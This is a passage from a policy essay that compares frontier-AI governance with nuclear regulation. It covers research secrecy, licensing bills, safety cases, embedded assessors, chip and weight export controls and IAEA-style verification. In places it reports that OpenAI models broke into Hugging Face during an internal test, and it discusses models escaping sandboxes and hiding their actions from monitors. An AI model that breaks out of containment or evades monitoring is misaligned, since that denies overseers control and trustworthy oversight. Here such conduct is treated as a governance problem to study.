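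The government would face an easier test if it restricted the release of models. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licensing scheme as a milder, administrative restraint, which can be lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge. A safety rule that applied regardless of what a model's output contained would only have to be substantially related to an important government interest. A rule aimed at particular content, such as instructions for biological weapons, would have to be narrowly drawn and serve a compelling interest.

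Even that stricter test does not require proof of imminent disaster. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that possible future harm might justify limits on releasing a model, though not a ban on publishing research.

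They wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive potential the way the bomb had. OpenAI's models later broke into Hugging Face, which is evidence that models can cause harm, but a judge asked to block a paper on cheaper training would need evidence about that paper. Someone would still have to gather the chips, train a model and then misuse it or lose control of it, so the harm would hardly be immediate. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren blocked an article that was also several steps from a working weapon, so another judge might block the paper too, although nobody disputed the effects of the weapon in Warren's case.

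Prosecuting researchers after publication would avoid the presumption against prior restraint, but a public trial may confirm the secret or reveal more of it. Mark and Scher note that officials often prefer to deal with leaks quietly for this reason. A trial over a secret training method could show foreign laboratories which method mattered.

### Are the ideas already out?

An AI secrecy law would have to cover far more people than Szilard's pact of 1939. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Many work for private companies, and some of the strongest, such as DeepSeek in China, are outside the United States. An American law could not stop DeepSeek from publishing a method that Americans were barred from publishing. The AEC could persuade the Dutch and West Germans to classify their centrifuge work,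 but they were American allies, unlike China.

Many advances in AI also require little equipment. In an analysis Scher cites, Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Eight cost about $250,000 in 2025, based on the price Scher and colleagues give for sixteen. Scher knows of no way to find every group with that few chips.

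The need for chips still provides some protection. Researchers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a rival who learns of a promising method may need a great deal of computing power to test it. Scher is less hopeful about guarding the ideas themselves, because an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge. An experienced AI engineer might need only a short conversation to understand how a rival had made training cheaper, whereas someone who stole a bomb design still needed skills that took years to acquire.

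Mark and Scher also expect leaks. In 2023, top-secret assessments of the war in Ukraine circulated on Discord, and the leaker, Jack Teixeira, later pleaded guilty. They concede that AI research would be even harder to protect, because people can share it and start using it on their own computers.

The philosopher Toby Ord draws a similar lesson from the Manhattan Project in a 2022 study that Hatz reviews. Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos, and Ord expects key ideas about AI to leak at a similar rate even under equally tight security. Rival teams would stay close behind, so a leading laboratory would have very little time to work on safety. He therefore rejects plans to leave safety research until just before someone builds powerful AI.

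The bomb project supports Ord's point about leaks more clearly than his point about how close rivals would be. Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb, largely because it had to create a plutonium industry. A rival AI developer that already has enough chips would not face that delay. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If so, secrecy would protect only a short lead, and a few leaks could erase much of it.

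Secrecy can also hinder safety research. Researchers outside the companies need to know how developers train a model to work out why it misbehaves, and most of them would not have access to a classified training method. Compartmentalisation reportedly created a similar risk at Oak Ridge during the war. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires.

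In MIRI's plan, Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once there is, among other things, an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work. Scientists can hardly reach that consensus if they are not allowed to examine the methods. The proposed treaty would let safety research continue, but a paper explaining how to control a model may also help someone build a more capable one. Scher accepts that the downstream effects of research are hard to predict and that clumsy restrictions could suppress legitimate work.

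### Narrower schemes

Supporters of restrictions have answers to some of these objections. Scher and colleagues want to restrict only research on more capable general-purpose AI, and would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The AEC made a comparable distinction when it opened basic science but kept weapons work secret.

But the proposals do not specify exactly which research they would cover. Scher's paper and *The Closing Window* both leave that question outside their scope. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject, such as weapon design, but "research that makes AI more capable" is defined by its effect, which may become clear only after large experiments. An engineer who halves the cost of training a model to read X-rays may have halved the cost of training any model. It would be easier to define research that would defeat monitoring, such as ways to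 train a large model on many small, scattered groups of chips. A law limited to such research would affect fewer people, though a ban on publishing the results would still have to pass the same First Amendment test.

*Temporary secrecy.* Mark and Scher point out that a secret is less likely to leak if officials need to keep it only briefly. Temporary secrecy suits the aim of keeping a lead, since a method loses much of its value once better ones replace it. Academics might also tolerate a six-month delay if they kept their claim to priority, as scientists did when the Breit committee withheld their papers in 1940. Temporary secrecy is poorly suited to preventing catastrophe, because the danger might last for decades, according to Scher and colleagues.

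A voluntary scheme would avoid most of the constitutional difficulty, because the government would not be forbidding anyone to speak. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret. Scher thinks that if they did so consistently, outsiders would have to rely on what the open-source community knew, which might be several months behind. The government could also offer contracts, as the AEC did with KMS Industries, under which a company accepts review of its papers in return for some benefit. Either arrangement would delay rivals, but a company that kept its method secret could still use it to build a dangerous model. A voluntary pact can also fail if one well-placed researcher chooses to publish, as Joliot-Curie did in 1939.

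All these schemes assume that people do the research. Scher guesses informally that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law. But he expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. *The Closing Window* warns that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective. A covert project could run copies of a capable model on hidden chips and make discoveries without publishing anything or recruiting scientists. To prevent that, governments would have to control the chips and the models.

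## Should frontier models be licensed and inspected as reactors are?

Governments could start inspecting AI companies on site now, because much of what inspectors would check is easy to observe, such as whether the computers that train a model can reach the internet. A licence certifying that a model is safe would be harder to justify. Reactor licensing relies on well-understood physics and long records of how equipment fails, and AI has no equivalent of either yet.

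### From a licensing agency to a testing programme

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline that included an independent licensing body. Congress enacted neither idea. In 2024 four senators proposed federal oversight in their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, but left open whether the regulator would be a new agency, the Commerce Department, the DOE or a coordinating body like the one that screens foreign investment. The framework listed the DOE's advantages as its national laboratories, expertise in high-performance computing and long experience with secret information.

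Hawley and Blumenthal chose the DOE for their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the main terms:

- The DOE would have 90 days to start the testing programme.
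- The programme would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.
- Nobody could deploy such a model without complying with the programme.
- Within 360 days the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for a permanent system.
- The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill's testing requirement is closer to a compulsory examination than to a reactor licence, because the bill leaves the permanent system for later. The DOE is a practical choice because its staff already handle Restricted Data and have tested Claude for nuclear risks. But choosing it would revive the conflict that led Congress to break up the AEC, since the energy secretary, Chris Wright, would be in charge of the tests while also promoting a crash effort to build AI.

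The threshold would also soon be outdated. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a developer who needs just over 10^26 operations today could build an equally capable model next year with about a third as many, and the bill would not cover that model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that a system's capabilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They would regulate large frontier AI developers instead of particular models, just as American law often regulates companies in finance and insurance.

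The ATOMIC Act would give the DOE's laboratories the narrower job of testing models for nuclear risks before release. According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), the bill's list of nuclear incidents includes "scheming behavior" related to nuclear weapons or facilities, as well as a model generating Restricted Data. An aide to Representative Maloy described the bill as research and said, "That's not putting guardrails on it."

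### A hazard scale and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* borrows more from nuclear regulation. The DOE's laboratories, the standards institute NIST and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define and publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The framework has no named sponsor, so its prospects are hard to judge.

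The framework bases this scale on the DOE's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. An AI scale could copy the DOE's rule that a facility's hazard rating doesn't take filters or alarms into account. Agencies would rate a model by what it can do with its refusals and filters switched off, and then decide which safeguards to require. This would make particular sense for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

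The measurement is harder to copy, because the framework provides no quantity that AI developers could measure the way nuclear operators weigh plutonium. Biosafety levels may be the better precedent, since officials assign them by judging how a germ spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. A model would probably need a separate rating for each danger, because it might be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at biology.

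Under the proposed framework, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during development, but would have no role in content moderation or business decisions. The framework compares them to federal overseers at large banks and nuclear plants, and to Pentagon staff stationed in weapons factories.

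Resident inspectors at a nuclear plant enforce a licence. The framework does not require a company to get permission to train or release a model, and it does not say that an examiner could stop the company from doing either. Its penalties apply to companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work and then conceal serious risks, recklessly ignore warnings or misrepresent their systems.

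### Who could stop a model?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closest to reactor licensing. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need federal authorisation to develop certain advanced models and approval to deploy them. The NRC's older procedure likewise requires a construction permit and then an operating licence. The bill goes beyond nuclear regulation by permanently banning superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violators.

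Representative Pramila Jayapal wants the government to license AI companies themselves, as it does national banks. Her framework would require them to renew their charters every ten years and get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear who would need a charter. Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

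OpenAI and Anthropic prefer weaker government powers than the NRC has over reactors. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments". This is much weaker than the licensing agency Altman wanted in 2023. Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge halt a model at the Commerce Department's request. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down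 without a judge's approval.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) shows that the bill would probably not have covered that attack, because it applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the attack began during an internal test of an unreleased model. An examiner already working inside OpenAI could at least have asked how the company had isolated the test.

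### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The operator writes it and the regulator looks for gaps. British nuclear operators must have safety cases for every stage from construction to decommissioning. In American licensing, the safety analysis report serves much the same purpose.

A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller ones that people can check. For a reactor, the main claim might be that the plant can lose outside power without damaging the reactor fuel. The operator would have to show that the backup generators will start, can run the cooling pumps and have enough fuel. An AI developer might claim that a model in training cannot act outside the company's systems. The developer would need evidence that the computers have no route to the internet, that monitors would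 catch an attempt to get out and that staff could stop the run in time.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had introduced them. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to outside users. But an OpenAI advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board provide the oversight. A nuclear operator also writes its own safety case, but an outside regulator can reject it.

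Safety cases can become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people responsible for it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. A developer whose earlier models have caused no disaster could make the same mistake.

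### The assessors at OpenAI

In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic said it would set up a similar programme. On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become embedded assessors. Critics told Boise State Public Radio that this fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

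Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, disclosed that its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without having been approved by OpenAI in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

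The NRC's resident inspectors have a stronger position than OpenAI's assessors. The inspectors work for the government and can question employees, and the plant's owner does not choose them. OpenAI chose its assessors and agreed on terms with them.

OpenAI also pointed out, fairly, that embedded assessment has no standards yet. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined OpenAI's June proposal and found that the evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors it would need did not exist. Brundage (2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Nat Purser, policy director at Brundage's institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the AP that it is becoming more difficult to understand why models do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing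 AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

### Failure rates and unknown capabilities

Reactor engineers can quantify much of the risk. They estimate how often a pump fails to start and how often its backup fails too, and combine many such estimates to calculate the chance of core damage. The NRC's benchmark is about one in 10,000 for each year a reactor runs. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts, for unrelated reasons, both will fail about once in a million. This calculation underestimates the risk if one event can disable both, as the tsunami disabled backup generators at Fukushima in 2011.

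Frontier developers have no comparable failure records, and tests provide less reassurance than they seem to. If a model passes all of 300 independent tests, the result shows with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than about 1 percent of the time. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the figure would apply only to the conditions tested, and a user with better software might get more capability from the same model.

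Like reactor designers, OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that others can help if one fails. With a capable model, the layers may not fail independently. Unlike a faulty pump, which has no ability to evade the next safety device, a model skilled enough to break out of a sandbox may also be able to hide its actions from the monitor.

The AEC licensed power reactors in the 1950s, long before the first full study of accident probabilities appeared in 1975. Its engineers considered the worst accident they found credible, added generous margins and kept reactors away from cities. An AI regulator could also begin with cautious conditions, such as no internet access during training and a small first release. But the AEC's engineers understood how heat and radiation would spread, so they had good reason to expect thick walls and distance to reduce the harm. An AI regulator would find it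 harder to know how much protection a small first release provides against a model whose abilities nobody has fully measured.

### What inspectors could check now

Inspectors do not need to predict everything a model could do. The NRC needed no reactor physics to close Peach Bottom over its sleeping operators. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can verify. Inspectors could start with these questions:

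| Question | What an inspector would examine |
|---|---|
| Can a model in training reach the internet? | Network settings, and the results of attempts to break out |
| Could someone steal the weights? | Who can copy the file, access logs, staged break-ins |
| Does the monitoring work? | Which uses it covers, and how quickly staff respond to a test alert |
| Did the developer run the tests it promised? | Dates, methods and full results, including failures |
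| Does it report incidents honestly? | Internal records, compared with what it told the government |

OpenAI has already made some claims that inspectors could check this way. It says it trains frontier models without live internet access, moniters every internal deployment that uses tools, and regularly has its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes. An inspector with access to the network could confirm the first claim within days and keep checking it afterward.

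Inspectors could start by holding each company to its own safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve such policies. They share features such as capability thresholds that trigger new safeguards, security for model weights and limits on deployment. But a company can rewrite a policy it finds inconvenient, so this would only be a stopgap until the government published its own rules.

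These checks would show whether a developer is careful, but not whether its model is safe. A developer could pass all of them and still release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for.

### What Congress would have to decide

Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to create any licensing scheme. A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and no statute clearly authorises an agency to license AI models. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. An agency that stretched an older statute to cover AI would therefore have a weak case.

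Even under a new law, the agency would normally have to publish its proposed rules, take public comments, respond to the important ones and justify the final version. A court can strike down a rule that the agency has not reasonably explained. Mark and Scher allow 208 days for one paperwork step, and a final 60-day review would bring the total to almost nine months. The 2025 bill would give the DOE 90 days to start testing, so Congress might have to waive some of the usual procedure or write the first requirements into the law.

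President Trump favours "self-policing" and could veto an AI bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to pass the Senate, but that it would be hard to find the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a veto. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the new Congress. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives would have to join them.

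### Slower entry and capture

Licensing could protect the companies that already lead the field, because they can afford lawyers and long reviews more easily than newcomers can. Fist, Khan and colleagues of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* against a regulatory apparatus that people could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, sees a related danger in secret or missing standards. He argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary review Trump ordered in June 2026 became licensing in practice, and that nobody knew what a developer had to do to pass. He expects that officials without a standard will always refuse approval.

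Supporters can answer that high thresholds would exempt most newcomers. Anthropic's draft would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A start-up below those thresholds would not need lawyers to comply. The cost would fall on companies about to cross the thresholds, the ones most likely to challenge the leaders.

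Delay is a stronger objection to licensing frontier models than to licensing reactors. The NRC certifies a reactor design for 15 years, so a company can spread the cost of an 18-month review over several plants. A frontier model might be obsolete before a review of that length ended. Inspectors who followed a model through its development could avoid much of this delay, because they would have done most of their work by the time the developer wanted to release it.

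Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is also a serious risk. AI companies have most of the expertise and could hire officials away, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have already drafted rules for their own oversight. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess the largest developers. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), each developer would have to hire one of these organisations itself, which would give the assessor a reason to please its client.

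Nuclear regulators have also had to deal with the problem of capture. Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1974, and the NRC reassigns its resident inspectors after at most seven years. An AI regulator could copy both rules and pay its assessors from a common fund, so that no developer could punish a critical report by hiring someone else. Voluntary assessment does not avoid capture either, since OpenAI decides which of its employees the assessors can speak to freely.

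## Can chips and model weights be controlled as nuclear materials and exports are?

Governments can control advanced chips to some extent, because chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Weights are much harder to control, because anyone who copies the file no longer depends on the company that trained the model. An inspector at an American laboratory cannot see what a company trains in another country, so proposals for international limits usually begin with chips.

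### Chips as the scarce input

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues against nuclear-style controls, but its description of the chip industry shows why the idea appeals to people. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch manufacturer, ASML. The American company Nvidia dominates chip design. A government that wanted to limit who can train a frontier model would need to deal with only a handful of firms, all in friendly places.

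In a 2024 study summarised by Hatz, Sastry and colleagues develop this idea. They argue that hardware gives governments a means of controlling AI that data and algorithms do not. Their logic of controlling an input comes from the nuclear field, but they do not claim that chips behave like uranium. Chips emit no radiation, for example, so hidden ones are harder to find.

| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Model weights |
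|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| How would an inspector check it? | Weigh it and analyse samples | Count the chips and read serial numbers | Examine the file, if the holder reveals it |
| What might expose a hidden stock? | Radiation, traces in dust | A large site's power supply and cooling | Very little |
| What happens when someone uses it? | A bomb consumes it | The chips are free for the next job | The file is unchanged |

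The difference in the last row makes chip smuggling more worrying in one way and less in another. A few kilograms of plutonium make one bomb, whereas smuggled chips can train one model after another until they wear out or become obsolete. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, so a smuggler has to move a great many.

### Export controls on chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The rule limited a chip's processing power and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia designed a version of its chip for China that exchanged data slowly enough to fall below the limit, and a year later the Commerce Department tightened the rule. Klyman and Piliero call Nvidia's conduct "repeated circumvention", although selling a chip that meets the published limit is legal.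 Nuclear suppliers had a similar problem when Iraq bought industrial goods that were not on their trigger list.

Some restricted chips reach China anyway, and Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale smuggling. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, so that only data crosses China's border. In January 2026 the department also relaxed its policy on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It began deciding licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

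Horowitz and Kahn think export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up, but also encourage those competitors to develop substitutes. Chinese firms may eventually learn to make comparable chips, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips anyone needs. Chip controls are therefore useful to a government that knows what it wants to do with the time. Nuclear export controls are more ambitious, since they aim to keep most countries from ever getting nuclear weapons.

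### Registers of large clusters

An export licence records where a chip was supposed to go, so a government needs some kind of register to know where it is a year later. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total power of any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. One Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15, so the threshold was roughly 100,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, a cluster of that size would complete 10^26 operations in a month, about the scale of the largest training runs then known. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

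The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set a far lower limit, requiring anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility. At the same 40 percent utilisation, 16 chips would take about 18 days to complete 10^22 operations, where the treaty would start to require approval, and almost five years to reach 10^24, where it would ban the run. A small undeclared cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily but not the ban, unless its owner had a much more efficient algorithm. The drawback of the lower limit is that inspectors would have to deal with university departments and small companies as well as a few enormous data centres.

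Any register needs a way to catch owners who lie. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* proposes that countries track one another's military AI computing, since computing leaves a measurable footprint. Engineers have also suggested building monitoring features into the chips or attaching separate devices to them. Either kind of monitor would have to withstand tampering by the owner, who might be a government with its own chip engineers.

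### How the IAEA keeps count

The International Atomic Energy Agency has accounted for civilian nuclear material for decades. According to *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), its central task is to detect in time if a country diverts a significant quantity of this material that it could use in weapons. The agency defines a significant quantity as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly what a first bomb might require. It aims to detect a loss within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and within about a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need more processing.

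1. The operator measures the material that enters and leaves each site, and the government reports the totals to the agency.
2. Inspectors compare the site's records with those reports. They count containers, weigh some of them and take samples.
3. They seal stored material and install cameras, so that they do not have to measure everything again on every visit.
4. They calculate whether anything is missing. If a plant began with 100 kilograms, received 50 and shipped 60, it should have 90. If inspectors find 88, the other 2 kilograms are "material unaccounted for".

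A discrepancy does not prove theft, because every measurement has some error. A large reprocessing plant can separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so an error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. This is partly why the agency relies on seals and cameras. The accounts also leave out any plant that the government never declared, which was the failure in Iraq. Many countries have since accepted stricter inspections, which give inspectors wider access and let them collect dust that may hold traces of secret enrichment. If the agency finds a violation, its board cannot punish the country but can report it to the UN Security Council.

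Chips would be easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can count them without measurement error. But a uranium sample shows how far the uranium has been enriched, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one used to forecast the weather. Inspectors would therefore need records of what the chips had computed and a way to verify them.

### An IAEA for AI

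Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited the IAEA as a model for governing AI, and Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI have called for an agency on its scale. Panda and James McKeon argue that people who borrow from nuclear verification often confuse two activities. One is the IAEA's work of checking that a country's civilian nuclear programmes remain civilian. The other is arms control, in which rival governments check each other's compliance with negotiated limits. Arms control checks may be extremely intrusive, as they were under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or entirely remote, like the sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests.

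A limit on training runs agreed between the United States and China would resemble arms control more than IAEA inspection. Both governments would want to continue some of their own work and would worry mainly about the other side's. Each would also have secrets to protect, and computing offers a way to check claims without exposing them that nuclear inspectors never had. Lawfare describes techniques by which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to the other that the result is genuine, without revealing the data. A developer might use them to prove that a training run had stayed below a limit, but the proof would not reveal an undeclared second data centre.

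Researchers disagree about how much verification is possible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed the record of three types of nuclear agreement. According to Hatz, it concluded that verifying AI agreements could become no harder than the nuclear cases governments have handled successfully, provided they focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also finds workable approaches for some agreements, but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. This caution is supported by Panda's reading of the nuclear record, which is that politics has obstructed verification more than technology has.

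Many of the works Hatz reviewed express doubt that an AI agency could simply copy the IAEA. They cite the IAEA's past trouble with enforcement, the speed at which software changes and the lack of international agreement on what the risks are. Several propose combining functions from different bodies, including those for aviation and climate science.

### Chips for Peace

In 1953 President Eisenhower offered other countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz summarises, adapts this "Atoms for Peace" bargain to AI. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict supplies of essential inputs, especially chips, to states that stayed out. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has proposed a similar scheme, based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would allow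 only states with adequate domestic regulation to possess powerful chips.

The offer of benefits matters because export controls alone give an excluded country nothing in return for its restraint. But the states that already have chips would write the rules, and critics have long complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their bombs. *Who watches the watchers*, a study of 128 arms-control agreements, finds that monitoring powers and the burden of compliance tend to increase together, while members' power to contest decisions lags behind. It concludes that an IAEA for AI could leave poorer countries with the burden and little authority, and that this would be unstable as well as unjust.

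In a 2025 work that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the treaty's relative success to the superpowers' interests. Once each could destroy the other, both gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. Boudreaux and colleagues do not expect a similar bargain on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a much more radical scheme before the IAEA existed. In 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal reasoned that inspectors could not reliably police nuclear plants owned by rival governments, so it recommended that an international authority own the dangerous operations. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman had chosen to represent the country, presented an amended version to the United Nations that June.

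Under Baruch's plan, the authority would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity. He added punishments for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet participation.

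In their 2021 study of the years 1944 to 1951, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the Baruch Plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, concern for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. In their summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, they write that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". They also draw on the episode to warn that secrecy damages deliberation and trust. American actions in 1946 probably made agreement harder. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, within weeks of Baruch's speech, and in August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended the sharing of nuclear information even with Britain.

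The case suggests that a rival will reject an agreement if it looks like a way to preserve someone else's lead. Boudreaux and colleagues apply this to AI, arguing that China would have little reason to accept a freeze on chips that left American companies permanently ahead, however good the inspections were. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that one case cannot prove a general rule, and Stalin might have refused even a fairer offer. Still, governments were seriously discussing international ownership of an entire industry within a year of Hiroshima, which shows how quickly a shock can widen the range of ideas officials will consider.

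### Export control of weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An ordinary gigabit connection could send it abroad in about four and a half hours. The original file would still be there, so nobody would notice anything missing.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department nevertheless brought certain weights under export control, as part of a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule also sorted countries into three groups for chip sales, with few limits for 18 close allies, caps for most countries, and tight restrictions on China, Russia and others under arms embargoes. For weights it worked as follows:

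- It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A company needed a licence to send their weights abroad, with exceptions for some transfers by companies based in the United States or the allied countries.
- Weights that anyone could download were exempt.
- A closed model was also exempt if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the control would have retreated as open models improved.

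The exemption for published weights follows ordinary export law, which, like the Part 810 rule on nuclear know-how, generally does not control information that is already public. The exemption had an odd result for AI. A company that kept its weights private needed permission to copy them to its own data centre in some countries, while a company that published them did not. Under the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, Restricted Data remains classified even after someone publishes it.

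Most of the rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The department promised a replacement and meanwhile issued guidance that covered only chips. The guidance warned companies against using advanced chips from China's Huawei and letting American chips train Chinese models that might have military uses. It also warned them about buyers who might be fronts for smugglers. Companies again needed no specific licence to export closed weights. In June 2026 the government issued an export order against one developer, Anthropic, rather than a rule for the whole class of models.

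Even a permanent rule would have had limited reach. Export licensing binds companies that apply for licences, but it does not stop someone from stealing the weights. A foreign competitor can also copy some of a closed model's capability without obtaining its weights, by querying it many thousands of times and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Control over weights therefore depends mostly on the developer's security. In War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons compares this with "surety", the American military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Armies can guard warheads in a few places and hope never to use them, whereas AI companies earn money by giving as many people as possible access to their models.

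### The case against the analogy

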